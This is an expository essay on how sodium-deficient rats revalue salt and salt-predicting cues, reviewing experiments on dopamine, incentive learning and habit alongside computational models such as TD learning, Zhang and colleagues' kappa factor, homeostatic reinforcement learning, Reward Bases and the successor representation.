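The evaluator's estimate of how much sodium a solution contains can also be wrong. Morrison and Young, in *Taste control over sodium intake in sodium deficient rats*, compared a sodium chloride solution with a weaker sodium carbonate solution, which rats find very similar in taste. Sodium-deficient rats drank equal amounts of the two, although the chloride solution contained five times as much sodium.

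Restoring sodium without the taste at first reduces salt appetite less than restoring it by mouth. Wolf, Jay Schulkin and P. E. Simson gave sodium-depleted rats enough salt water to make up their losses, either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach, and later offered them more. Rats that had tasted the salt drank about 2 ml, those that had received it by tube up to four hours earlier drank about 3 ml, and those that had received none drank 5 ml. The untasted salt took 16 hours to reduce the appetite almost as much as the tasted salt. Sodium in the body therefore reduces the appetite slowly, and the taste has a separate effect.

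A sodium-depleted rat that drinks lithium fits the evaluator reading, because its evaluator scores the taste highly. The rat would be an exception if we defined the evaluator by its biological purpose, as a detector of whatever restores sodium. An evaluator scores the features it can detect, which usually, but not always, accompany the benefit that made the evaluator worth having.

This circuit also does not fully explain why the salt lever attracted the rats when they had no sodium on their tongues. Experiments on salt drinking do not show where in the brain a need changes the value of a remembered taste.

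Some animals adjust the score at the sense organ. McDowell, Li and Gordon (2026), in *Modulation of attractive salt taste in Drosophila*, kept fruit flies on salty food for four days and found that the taste neurons that normally attract them to salt responded less to it. The same neurons responded to sugar as strongly as before. Injecting salt into the fly's abdomen had a similar effect, so the change did not require repeatedly tasting salt. A change in taste neurons could not make a lever attractive before any salt reaches the tongue, so rats must also adjust the score further inside the brain. This fits Grill's finding that the forebrain is necessary.

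### A shortage can strengthen later appetite without any salt to drink

Randall Sakai and colleagues, working with Epstein, depleted rats of sodium twice, a week apart. After the second depletion, the rats drank almost twice as much 3 per cent salt solution in two hours as rats do after their first. Stellar reports that the increase also appeared in rats that had received no salt water the first time and had recovered by eating their ordinary food, so it did not depend on learning from the first depletion how good salt water is.

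A TD learner would not have changed in this way, because the rats had never drunk the solution and had no prediction error to learn from. Their earlier need seems to have changed how strongly they responded to the next one.

The rats' ordinary food was salty, though, so they could in principle have learned from it that salt is good when they lack it. A further experiment by Epstein's group makes this less likely. Rats given aldosterone and angiotensin II instead of a first depletion also drank more salt after a later depletion. They had not been short of sodium, so their food had no shortage to relieve, although the hormones could still have made it taste better. Stellar also mentions that depletion lastingly increases the number of angiotensin receptors in the brain, so the same amount of hormone has a larger effect the next time. This change could explain the increased drinking without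 any learning.

After four sodium depletions, Sakai and colleagues' rats drank substantial amounts of 3 per cent salt solution every day, even though their sodium levels were normal. Females drank almost twice as much as males. However, *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* notes that only some studies have found that repeated depletion increases intake. Where it does, repeated need strengthens the motivation with little or no contribution from reward.

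### How dopamine responses to salt rise and fall

*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* shows that need can reverse the response of dopamine neurons to a taste. In recordings from six rats with normal sodium levels, salt water in the mouth reduced the activity of these neurons below its resting level. When the rats lacked sodium, the same salt water produced a larger peak than sugar water did. The need did not simply make the dopamine system more active, because the response to sugar fell slightly and, in a separate group of rats, depletion did not change the number of midbrain cells containing Fos. Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues found similar reversals in mice for salt and water, depending on which the mice needed.

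The response also changes as the need disappears. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, repeatedly infused salt water into the mouths of sodium-depleted rats while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. At first each infusion produced a burst of dopamine and signs of eagerness. Both persisted throughout the session when the solution was weak but faded when it was strong. In the rats that reached satiation, the change was abrupt, and dopamine fell just before the signs of eagerness did. This change came only after the rats had received enough sodium to replace what a depleted rat typically loses.

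This seems to conflict with the evidence that untasted salt takes hours to work fully. But Bazzino and colleagues' rats tasted every infusion, and the strong solution delivered both more sodium and a stronger taste, so either or both may have ended the appetite. The order of events suggests that dopamine could help change the behaviour, but the order would be the same if a common cause affected the dopamine neurons slightly before it affected the behaviour.

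There is direct evidence that salt appetite can work without dopamine in the accumbens. The experimenters who recorded from six rats also blocked dopamine receptors there, and salt-depleted rats still drank as much salt as ever, although they drank less water. Temporarily shutting down the whole accumbens did reduce salt drinking. The rats began drinking less often but drank for about as long as usual each time, which suggests that the accumbens contributes more to "wanting" salt than to "liking" it. The experimenters conclude that the change in the value of salt must originate elsewhere and that dopamine neurons only register it. They limit this conclusion to salt that a rat can drink without effort, because dopamine may matter more when the animal has to work or learn.

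### Hunger, thirst and the parts that need learning

Hunger and thirst have comparable neurons. AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus are active when an animal needs food, and some neurons in the subfornical organ are active when it needs water. Activity in either group appears to be unpleasant. In an experiment that Hsu and colleagues describe, animals came to avoid a flavour and a place they had experienced while researchers stimulated their AgRP neurons. Animals will also repeat an action that reduces activity in the thirst neurons.

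A lack of sodium probably feels bad too. Stimulating certain neurons near the locus coeruleus, in the brainstem, makes mice lick salt water and even rock salt, and puts them in a state they try to avoid. Tasting salt for one second quietens these neurons for several minutes. Salt delivered to the stomach does not quieten them in the short term, and neither does salt on the tongue when amiloride blocks the sodium channel.

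Discomfort could therefore help drive a rat's first approach to salt, but it does not explain how the rat recognises that salt will end the discomfort. Relief and reward may also be separate processes. *Temporally and Spatially Distinct Thirst Satiation Signals* reports that drinking triggers dopamine release in thirsty mice, but reducing the neural activity that drives their thirst does not.

Experience plays a larger part in what a hungry animal seeks than in what a sodium-deprived one seeks. Anthony Sclafani and colleagues infused sugar or fat into animals' stomachs while the animals consumed a particular flavour, and the animals came to prefer that flavour. They had to learn which flavour went with the calories, whereas rats recognise the taste of sodium without training. AgRP neurons also become less active when an animal sees food, before it has eaten any, and Hsu and colleagues take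 this to mean that learned associations influence these neurons. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, hunger increased the response of dopamine neurons to learned cues for food but not for water, and artificially induced hunger did the same.

Even thirst may be partly learned. Hsu and colleagues cite evidence that the hormone angiotensin II makes an animal drink partly because the animal has previously experienced its effects together with drinking. Mice also learn to prefer one fluid to another solely because it rehydrates them better, but they fail to learn this if experimenters silence their dopamine neurons after they drink.

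Outside the laboratory, an animal has to find salt before it can taste it, which involves both innate and learned behaviour. *The olfactory detection of sodium and lithium salts by sodium deficient cattle* (1983) describes how cattle that lack sodium become able to smell very small amounts of salt and start to move about in search of it. Once they find a source, they learn the behaviour that led them to it and strengthen it by repetition.

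## Formulas that change a cue's value without new learning

A rat's innate reaction to the taste of sodium cannot by itself determine how the rat responds to a metal lever. Some process must combine the rat's current need with what it learned earlier about the lever, and several researchers have tried to express that process as a formula. The formulas differ mainly in what they assume the rat stores during training and where its need enters the calculation.

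### Why a stored value changes too late

Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of −1, and salt water is worth +1 to a rat that lacks sodium. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore the delay between lever and salt. Each pairing of the two then moves the lever's value V part of the way towards the value of the salt. With a learning rate of 0.1:

new V = V + 0.1 × (1 − V)

When the lever first appears in the new state, V is still −1, so a TD learner avoids the lever as before. V rises to −0.8 after one pairing, −0.62 after two and about −0.46 after three. It is still slightly negative (−0.06) after six pairings and turns positive (+0.04) only after the seventh.

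A higher learning rate would not solve the problem. Even with a rate of 1, replacing the old value would take one new pairing, and the rats approached the lever before they had any. The ten presentations without salt would only shrink V from −1 to about −0.35, leaving it negative.

Giving the learner separate entries for "lever when sodium is normal" and "lever when sodium is low" would not produce the reversal. At the first encounter with the lever in the low-sodium state, the entry for that state would be empty or, if the learner filled it in from the most similar situation it knew, negative. Millidge and colleagues point out that separate entries also make learning slower, because the learner has to discover the effect of every level of every need from scratch.

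### Adding a factor for the state of the body

Zhang and colleagues leave the stored value alone and change how the animal uses it. They introduce a factor κ (kappa), a positive number that stands for the current state of the body and brain. When the cue appears, κ acts on the learned reward r and produces a temporary value r̃, which determines how strongly the animal "wants" the cue. If the animal's state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and r̃ equals r. An appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1. The formula has two versions:

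multiplying: r̃ = κr

adding: r̃ = r + log κ

Multiplying a cue's value by κ works well for hunger and sugar. If sugar was worth 2 during training, a κ of 3 makes its cue worth 6 and a κ of 0.5 makes it worth 1. But multiplying cannot account for the salt lever. If the lever starts at −2, a κ of 3 makes it more repulsive, at −6, and a κ of 0.1 brings it close to indifference, at −0.2. Because κ must be positive, the product stays negative and the lever never becomes attractive. Adding log κ can make it attractive. If log κ is 5, the lever's value becomes −2 + 5 = +3.

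With natural logarithms, that would take a κ of about 148, so the same κ has very different effects in the two versions. Zhang and colleagues' simulation starts from only −1.3 and uses values of κ up to 5. The logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, which brings the cue to roughly +0.3, while a κ of 2 would leave it at about −0.6. In the additive version, then, a weak need makes a bad cue less bad, and only a strong need makes it attractive.

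The stored value stays the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues describe a "firewall" between motivation and learning. When the need passes, κ returns to 1 and the lever is worth −2 again, without any unlearning. The rats behaved roughly this way after they recovered, although by then they had also tasted the salt.

Each appetite needs its own κ. If the brain added 5 to every cue's value, the control lever would also have become attractive, but the rats kept ignoring it. Zhang and colleagues say they have not worked out how a particular κ is applied to the right cues.

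The formula also looks only one step ahead. In the multiplicative version, κ changes the reward that is due next, and everything after that keeps its stored value:

Ṽ(now) = κr + γV(next)

Suppose a light comes on, then a lever appears, and food worth 1 arrives with the lever. With γ at 0.9, training gives the lever a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9. If hunger then sets κ to 2, the lever's value doubles but the light's stays at 0.9, because no food arrives with the light. This fits recordings from rats on amphetamine, in which the cue nearest the reward gained the most.

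### Which strength of salt should a rat prefer?

Zhang and colleagues considered replacing the two versions with a single multiplicative one in which κ can be negative, so that −1 × −2 gives +2. They rejected this because it would reverse the order of similar outcomes. Suppose that weak, medium and strong salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3 to a rat in its normal state. Multiplying by −1 makes them worth +1, +2 and +3, so the solution the rat disliked most becomes its favourite. Adding 4 gives +3, +2 and +1, which keeps the order. They argue that real reversals usually keep the order, so the least bad outcome becomes the best once all of them are good.

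Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, accept the point about order but object to switching formulas. A modeller must know whether a value will change sign before choosing to multiply or add, and presumably the rat's brain would have to know too.

Their alternative uses only multiplication, but it divides salty water into separate properties, each with its own need. One term represents the sodium that the water supplies, and the other represents the danger of too much salt in the blood:

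value = κ(sodium) × r(sodium) + κ(danger) × r(danger)

They set r(sodium) at 0.5 and r(danger) at 0 for a moderate solution, and r(sodium) at 1 and r(danger) at −1 for a strong one. The weight on danger stays at 2 while the need for sodium varies. The first three rows below use their values, and the last row applies the formula to a stronger need.

| κ(sodium) | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
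|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much sodium already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The strong solution goes from clearly bad to good, but at a need of 3 the rat still prefers the moderate one. Sugar has its own term, so a need for salt does not affect it. The strong solution is attractive but less preferred than the moderate one only while κ(sodium) is between 2 and 4. Above 4, the rat prefers the strong solution, which is the result Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid. Smith and Read acknowledge this and reply that a living body probably cannot reach so strong a need, but they give no measurement of κ(sodium), so this is a guess. Their version with separate systems for approach and avoidance has the same limitation.

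The flip may not be a fault. The tone and lever experiments each used a single strength of salt, so neither shows which strength a depleted rat would choose. In the additive version, the order of preference never changes, however severe the need. If rats came to prefer the stronger solution as they became more depleted, that would favour Smith and Read's model. This experiment looks fairly easy to do.

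Smith and Read assume that the cue leads the rat to "imaginarily retaste" the solution. The model then predicts a reversal at the first encounter, but only because r(sodium) is already positive when the need appears. Smith and Read leave open whether a taste for salt is learned or innate. As far as anyone knows, the rats at the lever had never before been short of salt, so for them the positive value of r(sodium) would have to be innate.

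### Reward as a return to balance

Neither model explains where κ comes from. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin began with the body instead, in a theory called homeostatic reinforcement learning. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applied it to salt. The body has an ideal level of sodium, called the set point. The further the actual level is from the set point, the greater the drive D, and reward is the reduction in drive that an outcome brings about:

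reward = D(before) − D(after)

The shape of D is adjustable. Suppose D is the square of the distance from the set point, the set point is 10, and each drink of salt water adds 2 units of sodium. If a rat with a sodium level of 6 takes a drink, its level rises to 8 and its drive falls from 16 to 4, so the reward is 12. The next drink brings it to 10, for a reward of 4. If it drinks again, its level rises to 12 and its drive rises from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. The same drink can be a reward or a punishment, depending on how much sodium the rat already has.

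This is a non-circular evaluator, because an experimenter could in principle work out the reward by measuring the rat's sodium level, without watching what the rat does.

In Duriez and colleagues' model, the animal estimates from taste how much sodium a drink will supply, because drinking changes the body too slowly to provide an immediate signal. The estimate has an innate starting value, and experience corrects it. When simulated rats short of sodium had only lithium to drink, they drank it at first because of its taste, then stopped once their estimate had fallen nearly to zero. Simulated rats that drank both sodium and lithium ended with an estimate about half the true value for sodium. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on real rats.

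Would such an agent approach the salt lever before tasting salt? The introduction to the paper suggests that it would, because it describes the values of actions as changing dynamically with the animal's internal state. The equations do not bear this out. They update an action's value v only after the agent performs the action:

new v = v + ε × (reward − v − cost)

Here ε is the learning rate, and the cost is the effort of approaching and drinking. Suppose a rat at its set point has learned that drinking salt water is worth −4. Its sodium then falls to 6, and a drink would now bring a reward of 12, but v remains −4 because the rat has not drunk any since. If it does drink, with ε at 0.1 and a cost of zero, v rises only to −2.4.

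The simulated rats succeed because they choose partly at random and sometimes try an action with a low value. One of them had learned to avoid lithium while it had plenty of sodium. When it later ran short of sodium, it had to take an exploratory drink before it discovered that the taste was rewarding again. The rats at the lever couldn't make this discovery because they received no salt. Millidge and colleagues make the same criticism of homeostatic models in general.

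A small change seems enough to fix this. If the agent had stored how much sodium follows the lever, rather than how good the sodium was, it could calculate the reduction in drive whenever the lever appeared. In the example, it would expect 2 units, calculate a reward of 12 and approach immediately.

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, propose something close to this. They define motivation, m, as the set point minus the current level, and the value of a cue as m × V, where V is the amount of the substance that the cue predicts. A rat at 6 with a set point of 10 has a motivation of 4, so a lever that predicts 2 units is worth +8. If the same rat had a level of 12, m would be −2 and the lever would be worth −4.

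Multiplication works here because V is an amount of salt, which is positive whether or not the rat liked the salt. The sign of the cue's value therefore comes entirely from m, which describes the rat's current state. Multiplication failed for Zhang and colleagues because their V was a memory of disgust.

The product m × V is only an approximation for small amounts. A rat 4 units short that received 8 units would end up as far above its set point as it had been below and would gain nothing, yet the formula gives 32. At the set point m is zero, so a well-supplied rat should be indifferent to the salt lever, but real rats fled from it. The formula produces avoidance only if the rats had more sodium than was ideal. That is possible for animals on salty food, but nobody measured it.

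There is a second difficulty. In this model motivation also affects learning, and V changes in proportion to m²:

change in V = α × m² × (r − V)

van Swieten and Bogacz used an m of 0.2 for rats close to balance and 2 for depleted rats, so the depleted ones learned a hundred times faster. This reproduces the finding by Cone and colleagues that rats trained on a salt cue in their normal state had no dopamine response to the cue when they were later depleted. But the rats in the lever experiment also trained in their normal state, and they had plainly learned what the lever meant. The formula can allow for this if their m was well below zero, since a negative number squared is positive. It would then remain to explain why two groups of rats with normal sodium had such different values of m.

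### Separate values for salt, sugar and water

Reward Bases, the model proposed by Millidge and colleagues, extends the same idea to several needs at once and to outcomes that arrive after a delay. Instead of one value function, the learner has one for each kind of outcome that matters to it, such as food, water and salt. Each has its own prediction error and learns by the ordinary TD rule:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(now)

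The learner then combines these values using its current needs as weights:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + m₃V₃ + …

Suppose training has given the salt lever a salt value of 1 and the sugar lever a sugar value of 1, and all other values are zero. In the rat's normal state, the weight on sugar is 1 and the weight on salt is −1, so the salt lever is worth −1, the sugar lever +1 and the control lever 0. After the injections, the weight on salt becomes +1, so the salt lever is worth +1 and the other two are unchanged. This change happens as soon as the need arises, and it matches what the rats did.

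Millidge and colleagues compare their model with a similar one that applies m earlier, scaling the reward by need during learning and later adding up the stored values without weighting them. A rat that learned this way would have stored −1 for the salt lever, and a change in its needs could not alter that value until it tasted salt again. The two models behave identically as long as needs stay constant, so only a revaluation experiment can distinguish them.

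Millidge and colleagues used Reward Bases to reproduce the rats' approach to the salt lever in simulation. They scaled the simulated values to match the behavioural data, and they assumed that the brain tracks salt by default and gives it a weight that can change sign. The simulation therefore shows that the formula can produce the reversal, but it does not show that rats use the formula.

A more independent test is whether some dopamine neurons respond more to one kind of reward than to another, as they should if the brain computes a separate prediction error for each kind. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. In seven of them, far more than expected by chance, the response depended on the kind of reward as well as on how much the monkey valued it. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of the juice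 and banana errors. This is weak support because it comes from one animal. The experiment also did not vary the monkey's needs, so it bears only on whether the brain learns separate values.

With only one dimension for salt, the model also has the ordering problem. A weight of −1 makes strong salt water worse than weak, and a weight of +1 makes it better. Adding a dimension for the harm or unpleasantness of strong salt would fix this and make the model much like Smith and Read's, which is also a weighted sum.

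The main limitation of Reward Bases is that it can instantly revalue only combinations of what it already tracks. A rat that keeps separate values for salt, sugar and water can respond at once to any change in those three needs. If it needed a substance it had never tracked, it would have no stored value to weight and would have to learn from scratch. This might be why a new shortage of sodium sends rats straight to salt while a shortage of protein leaves them more dependent on learning, although Millidge and colleagues think protein may be among the things animals track.

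In the model, "reward" refers to how much salt arrived, not how good it was. Salt is therefore a "reward" from the start, and someone could argue on that basis that the rats had been rewarded at the lever, but this use of the word does not support the strict reading.

### The successor representation

Another way to separate what will happen from how good it is comes from Peter Dayan, who introduced the successor representation in 1993. The learner stores how much it can expect to be in each later situation, counting distant visits for less, and multiplies these numbers by the current reward in each situation:

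V(lever) = the sum of M(lever, situation) × r(situation)

If salt always arrives one step after the lever and γ is 0.9, then M(lever, salt) is 0.9. The lever is worth −0.9 while the reward for salt is −1, and its value becomes +0.9 as soon as that reward changes to +1.

The successor representation can handle any change in reward, including one along a dimension that nobody anticipated, but it needs more memory than Reward Bases. Millidge and colleagues tested both methods in a simulated room of 36 squares containing three objects, where the valuable object changed from time to time. The two performed about equally well, and both adapted much faster than a TD learner. Reward Bases stored 108 numbers, three for each square, and the successor representation stored 1,296, one for each pair of squares.

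The successor representation does not explain how the rats know that the reward for salt is now +1, when they remember it only as −1. Reward Bases does explain this, because the need the rat senses supplies the new weight.

### Predicting the taste and scoring it again

Dayan and Berridge argue that Zhang and colleagues' formula implicitly requires a model, because it depends on knowledge that a stored value doesn't contain. To apply the κ for salt to the salt lever, the brain has to know that the lever leads to salt. It must also account for the state in which it learned the old value, and separate the next reward from later ones. Berridge was one of Zhang's co-authors, but he and Dayan treat the formula as a description of how the value changes, not an explanation of how the brain changes it.

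They write the value of a cue as a model-based prediction instead. In the simplest case, where only the next event matters, it is:

V(cue, need) = the sum of P(outcome, given the cue) × r(outcome, need)

P is the probability that the outcome follows the cue, and r is the outcome's value in the rat's present state. The rat learns P during training. If salt always follows the lever and the salt's value changes from −1 to +1, the lever's value also changes from −1 to +1. If salt followed only half the time, the lever's value would change from −0.5 to +0.5. The full formula extends the same calculation to later events.

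All of this depends on having the correct r for a state the rat has never been in. Dayan and Berridge's equation gives the correct answer if the brain can score salt in the new state without tasting it, but it doesn't explain how the brain does this.

One possible explanation is stimulus substitution, Pavlov's idea that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory areas of the brain as the outcome it predicts. If the lever partly activated the rat's representation of saltiness, the innate evaluator could respond much as it does to salt on the tongue. This would require no planning, and it would explain why rats licked their lips at the metal lever. The rat need not mistake the lever for salt. When the arrival of another rat signals food, a hungry rat approaches and grooms the newcomer and does not try to eat it.

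Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is simple. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats without a neocortex, the outer layer of the brain usually associated with planning, could still revalue what they had learned about salt the first time they lacked sodium. Those rats kept the deeper parts of the forebrain, so the result is compatible with Grill's other evidence that the forebrain is necessary.

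Zhang and colleagues object to a model-based explanation because "wanting" rises when a cue appears and falls almost as soon as the cue goes away, although the need persists. They think a planner that had worked out that salt was now good should keep that conclusion. This may be a fair objection to elaborate planning, but it is a weak objection to stimulus substitution, which would stop when the cue stopped activating the taste.

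A bigger worry is that the account predicts revaluation too often, since animals do not always revalue a cue when their needs or tastes change. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training can blur the predicted outcome into something as vague as "tasty food", so that a change in the value of one particular food no longer affects it. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes contrasts the salt lever with a case in which thirsty rats seemed not to know how good sugar water would be. Dayan and Berridge concede that nobody had worked out a complete algorithm for this kind of valuation.

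### How the models compare

Every model that predicts the reversal contains an innate rule that makes salt better when the body lacks sodium. The rule does not come from the rat's history of reward in any of these models, which is what we would expect on the evaluator reading. But the modellers included the rule because they already knew what the rats had done, so the fact that their formulas succeed is not further evidence for that reading. The last column of the table refers to the first time the salt lever appears in the new state, before the rat has tasted any salt.

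| Model | Learned beforehand | Built in | Reversal at first encounter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning | One value for the lever | How good each outcome is when it arrives | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, multiplying | The lever's learned reward | A positive κ for each appetite | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, adding | The lever's learned reward | A κ for each appetite | Yes, if log κ is large enough |
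| Smith and Read | Which properties the outcome has | A need for each property, and a positive score for sodium | Yes, if the need outweighs the danger |
| Duriez and colleagues | A value for each action, and a corrected estimate of the sodium in a taste | The set point, the drive and a first estimate for the taste | No, only after a drink |
| van Swieten and Bogacz | The amount of salt that the lever predicts | The set point, which determines m | Yes, if m was negative during training |
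| Reward Bases (Millidge and colleagues) | A separate value for each kind of outcome | The list of kinds, and a weight for each that follows need | Yes, if the weight on salt changes from negative to positive |
| Successor representation | Which situations follow the lever | Nothing that rescores salt | Only if something else supplies the new worth of salt |
| Dayan and Berridge | Which outcome follows the lever | A way to score the outcome in the present state | Yes, if the scoring needs no experience of that state |

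## When animals fail to act on a need they have not yet experienced

Several of the formulas that reproduce the salt lever result imply that an animal revalues whatever it can foresee as soon as its needs change. Rats often fail to do this. In the late 1980s, Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one of which produced sugar water and the other food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and let them press and pull with no food or drink delivered. Sugar water relieves thirst and dry pellets do not, yet the rats favoured the action that had produced sugar water only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty.

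### Rats that had to taste the drink first

Dickinson and Dawson gave the rats sugar water and pellets on other days, without the lever or the chain, some rats while thirsty and others, as a control, while hungry. Drinking the sugar water while thirsty had its effect whether it came before or after the training. In a further experiment, drinking sugar water while thirsty was enough on its own, but drinking plain water was not, so the rats had to learn about this particular drink. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, trace the idea to Tolman, who argued in 1949 that an animal learns what something is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state. Dickinson and Dawson called this incentive learning.

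Going from hunger to thirst changes two needs at once, so later experiments varied only one. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained 28 rats to press a lever for a flavoured, energy-rich drink while they had plenty of water. Half the rats had also tasted the drink after 22.5 hours without water, and the other half had tasted it only when not thirsty. The experimenters then made half of each group thirsty and gave all the rats the lever, which no longer produced anything.

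The thirsty rats that had tasted the drink while thirsty pressed more than the rest. Rats that were equally thirsty but had never tasted the drink while thirsty did not press reliably more than rats with plenty of water. When the drink came back, both thirsty groups worked hard for it, so the rats that had not anticipated its value found it just as rewarding. Each group had only seven rats, and the key statistical result only just passed the usual threshold. The group that pressed most had also pressed faster than the other thirsty group at the end of training (6.2 presses a minute against 4.2), although the analysis allowed for this.

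Rats are just as slow to notice that they no longer need something. Bernard Balleine showed this for hunger in 1992, and Lopez and colleagues found the same for thirst. Their 32 rats learned to press for a drink while thirsty and then had free access to water before the test. Rats that had tasted the drink when they were not thirsty pressed 40 per cent as much as in their last training session, while rats without that experience pressed 107 per cent as much.

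The other half of the rats were still thirsty during the test, and they pressed only 53 or 66 per cent as much as before, depending on their earlier experience. So rats that no longer needed the drink seemed to work harder for it than rats that did. Lopez and colleagues treat this as chance because the difference in total presses was not statistically significant, but it shows how noisy the measurements were.

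Their next experiment is more convincing because it compared two actions by the same rat. Each of 24 rats first tasted one drink while thirsty and another while not thirsty. Later, when thirsty, the rats earned one of the drinks with a lever and the other with a chain. After drinking their fill of water, they cut back on the action that had earned the drink they had first tasted while not thirsty. The cage was equally associated with both drinks, so the rats must have remembered which action produced which drink.

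An older experiment on heat resembles the salt lever more closely, because an unpleasant outcome became a desirable one. R. W. Hendersen and J. Graham taught rats in a hot chamber to avoid a heat lamp, then tested them in a cold one. The warmth should now have been welcome, but the rats avoided the lamp as much as before. Only rats that had previously felt its heat in the cold avoided it less. If rats always revalued remembered outcomes to fit their current needs, as they seem to have done with salt, they should have stopped avoiding the lamp at once.

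However, incentive learning is not always necessary. The laboratory that studied hungry rats after making them thirsty also trained thirsty rats to press for either sugar water or salt water, then tested them when they were hungry. The rats that had earned sugar water pressed more, despite having no special experience of it while hungry. The experimenters attributed this to an asymmetry between the two needs. Thirsty rats tend to eat less dry food, so they may have been partly hungry during training and learned then that sugar water relieves hunger.

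### Opening the flap without pressing the lever

To get food, Balleine's rats had to press a lever, which delivered it to a recess in the wall, and then push open a flap to reach it. Rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full but rarely opened the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when they were first tested hungry but opened the flap often. None of the rats had tasted the food in the state in which they were tested.

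This result is striking because the food, the rats and their past experience were the same for both actions. If the rats had learned earlier in life that food is better when they are hungry, that knowledge should have affected how they used the lever as well as the flap. The smell of food behind the flap might have contributed to the difference, but later experiments suggest that what mattered was how close each action was to the food.

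*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes two such experiments from 1995. In one, Balleine and his colleagues removed the flap, so that rats only had to press the lever to get food. Pressing then responded to a change in hunger without incentive learning. In the other, they trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for food pellets, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. Rats that had eaten their fill of ordinary food immediately did less of the second action, but they did less of the first only if they had tasted the pellets while full.

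The 2005 experiments tested whether the same was true when the outcome had become disgusting. Sixteen thirsty rats learned the two-action sequence for plain water, then had a single session with sugar water as the reward instead. The experimenters injected half the rats with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, so that they associated the sugar water with feeling ill. The other half received the injection six hours later, too late to make that connection. The next day, with nothing to drink, the two groups performed the first action equally often, but the rats that had become ill straight after drinking performed the second less often. When the sugar water returned, these rats soon reduced both actions.

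In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after drinking, and half of them tasted the sugar water again before the test. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second, which was closer to the drink and had already adjusted. The first action adjusted only after the rats had found out that the drink now tasted bad.

An experiment by Robert Rescorla had seemed to contradict the need for incentive learning. He trained hungry rats to perform two actions, pressing and pulling, one for food pellets and the other for sugar water. He then paired one of these rewards with illness. The rats immediately performed the action that had earned that reward less often, without having tasted the reward again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats did not have to open a flap to get the reward, so pressing and pulling were the last actions before it.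 Both sets of results can therefore be right.

Even incentive learning does not always change what a rat does. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that the effect of incentive learning depended on how much training the rats had received. After very long training, rats may keep pressing at the same rate even when they know they no longer want the food. Psychologists call this behaviour a habit, and it is what we would expect if the action's own stored value controlled it.

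### Dilute sugar water and a lever that never produced salt

In 1996, B. E. Shipley and Ruth Colwill repeated the experiment with hungry rats that became thirsty, but found that the rats immediately favoured the sugar-water action. According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the difference was that Shipley and Colwill had used more dilute sugar water. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they tried this. They suggested that very dilute sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk while thirsty all their lives, so the rats had already done their incentive learning before the experiment.

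The explanation is plausible, but it came after the result, and "similar enough to water" is hard to define in advance. One could test it by raising rats that had never drunk plain water while thirsty. The explanation also shows how hard it is to be sure that an animal has no relevant experience. The same doubt applies to the salt lever, though brine resembles salty food much less than dilute sugar water resembles water.

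Salt may be a special case because rats recognise it innately and do not have to learn its worth. In experiments with levers that deliver liquid, sodium-depleted rats press more if they have previously earned sodium, but Dickinson and D. J. Nicholas (1983) showed that this apparent support for the idea is misleading.

In Byrnes's simplified account of their design, rats could drink salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, while the door to the plain water opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the doors were reversed. Both groups had equal access to the two drinks. The experimenters then sealed the doors, disconnected the lever and induced a need for sodium.

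Both groups pressed the lever equally often, even though the lever had never produced salt for one of them. Yet the need for sodium increased pressing, and rats that had received more salt water during training pressed more. The rats had evidently associated salt with the cage. When they needed salt, being in the cage made them more active in general, and pressing the lever was one of the few things they could do.

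The rats valued being in a place where salt had appeared, but they valued pressing no differently whether or not it produced salt. Salt may still be a special case, since thirst and a new sodium deficiency need not work alike. But on this evidence, a need for sodium does not immediately change the value of an action a few steps away from the salt.

### Dopamine responses to salt and its cue

Cone and colleagues found a similar difference in the brain between dopamine responses to strong salt water and to a cue for it. Earlier studies had nearly always used outcomes that animals like from the start, so they could not show whether a cue learned without any good experience of the outcome would acquire a dopamine response.

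In sodium-depleted rats, salt triggered dopamine release at the first taste. A cue that the rats had learned while their sodium was normal did not trigger release when they later became depleted. It did so only after they had experienced the salt as good, and from then on the response to the cue depended on their current need.

TD learning would explain why the dopamine response to the salt cue took so long to appear, but a single stored value could not make the response come and go with the need. The pattern is much more like incentive learning, in which a rat must first experience the outcome in a particular state and can then use that knowledge whenever the state returns. The dopamine response therefore resembled lever pressing for sugar water, not the immediate rush to the salt lever.

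The two salt experiments are compatible if a cue can become attractive without a burst of dopamine in the accumbens. An important difference between the two cues could also reconcile them. The salt lever was an object the rats could approach and gnaw, and it had long signalled something disgusting.

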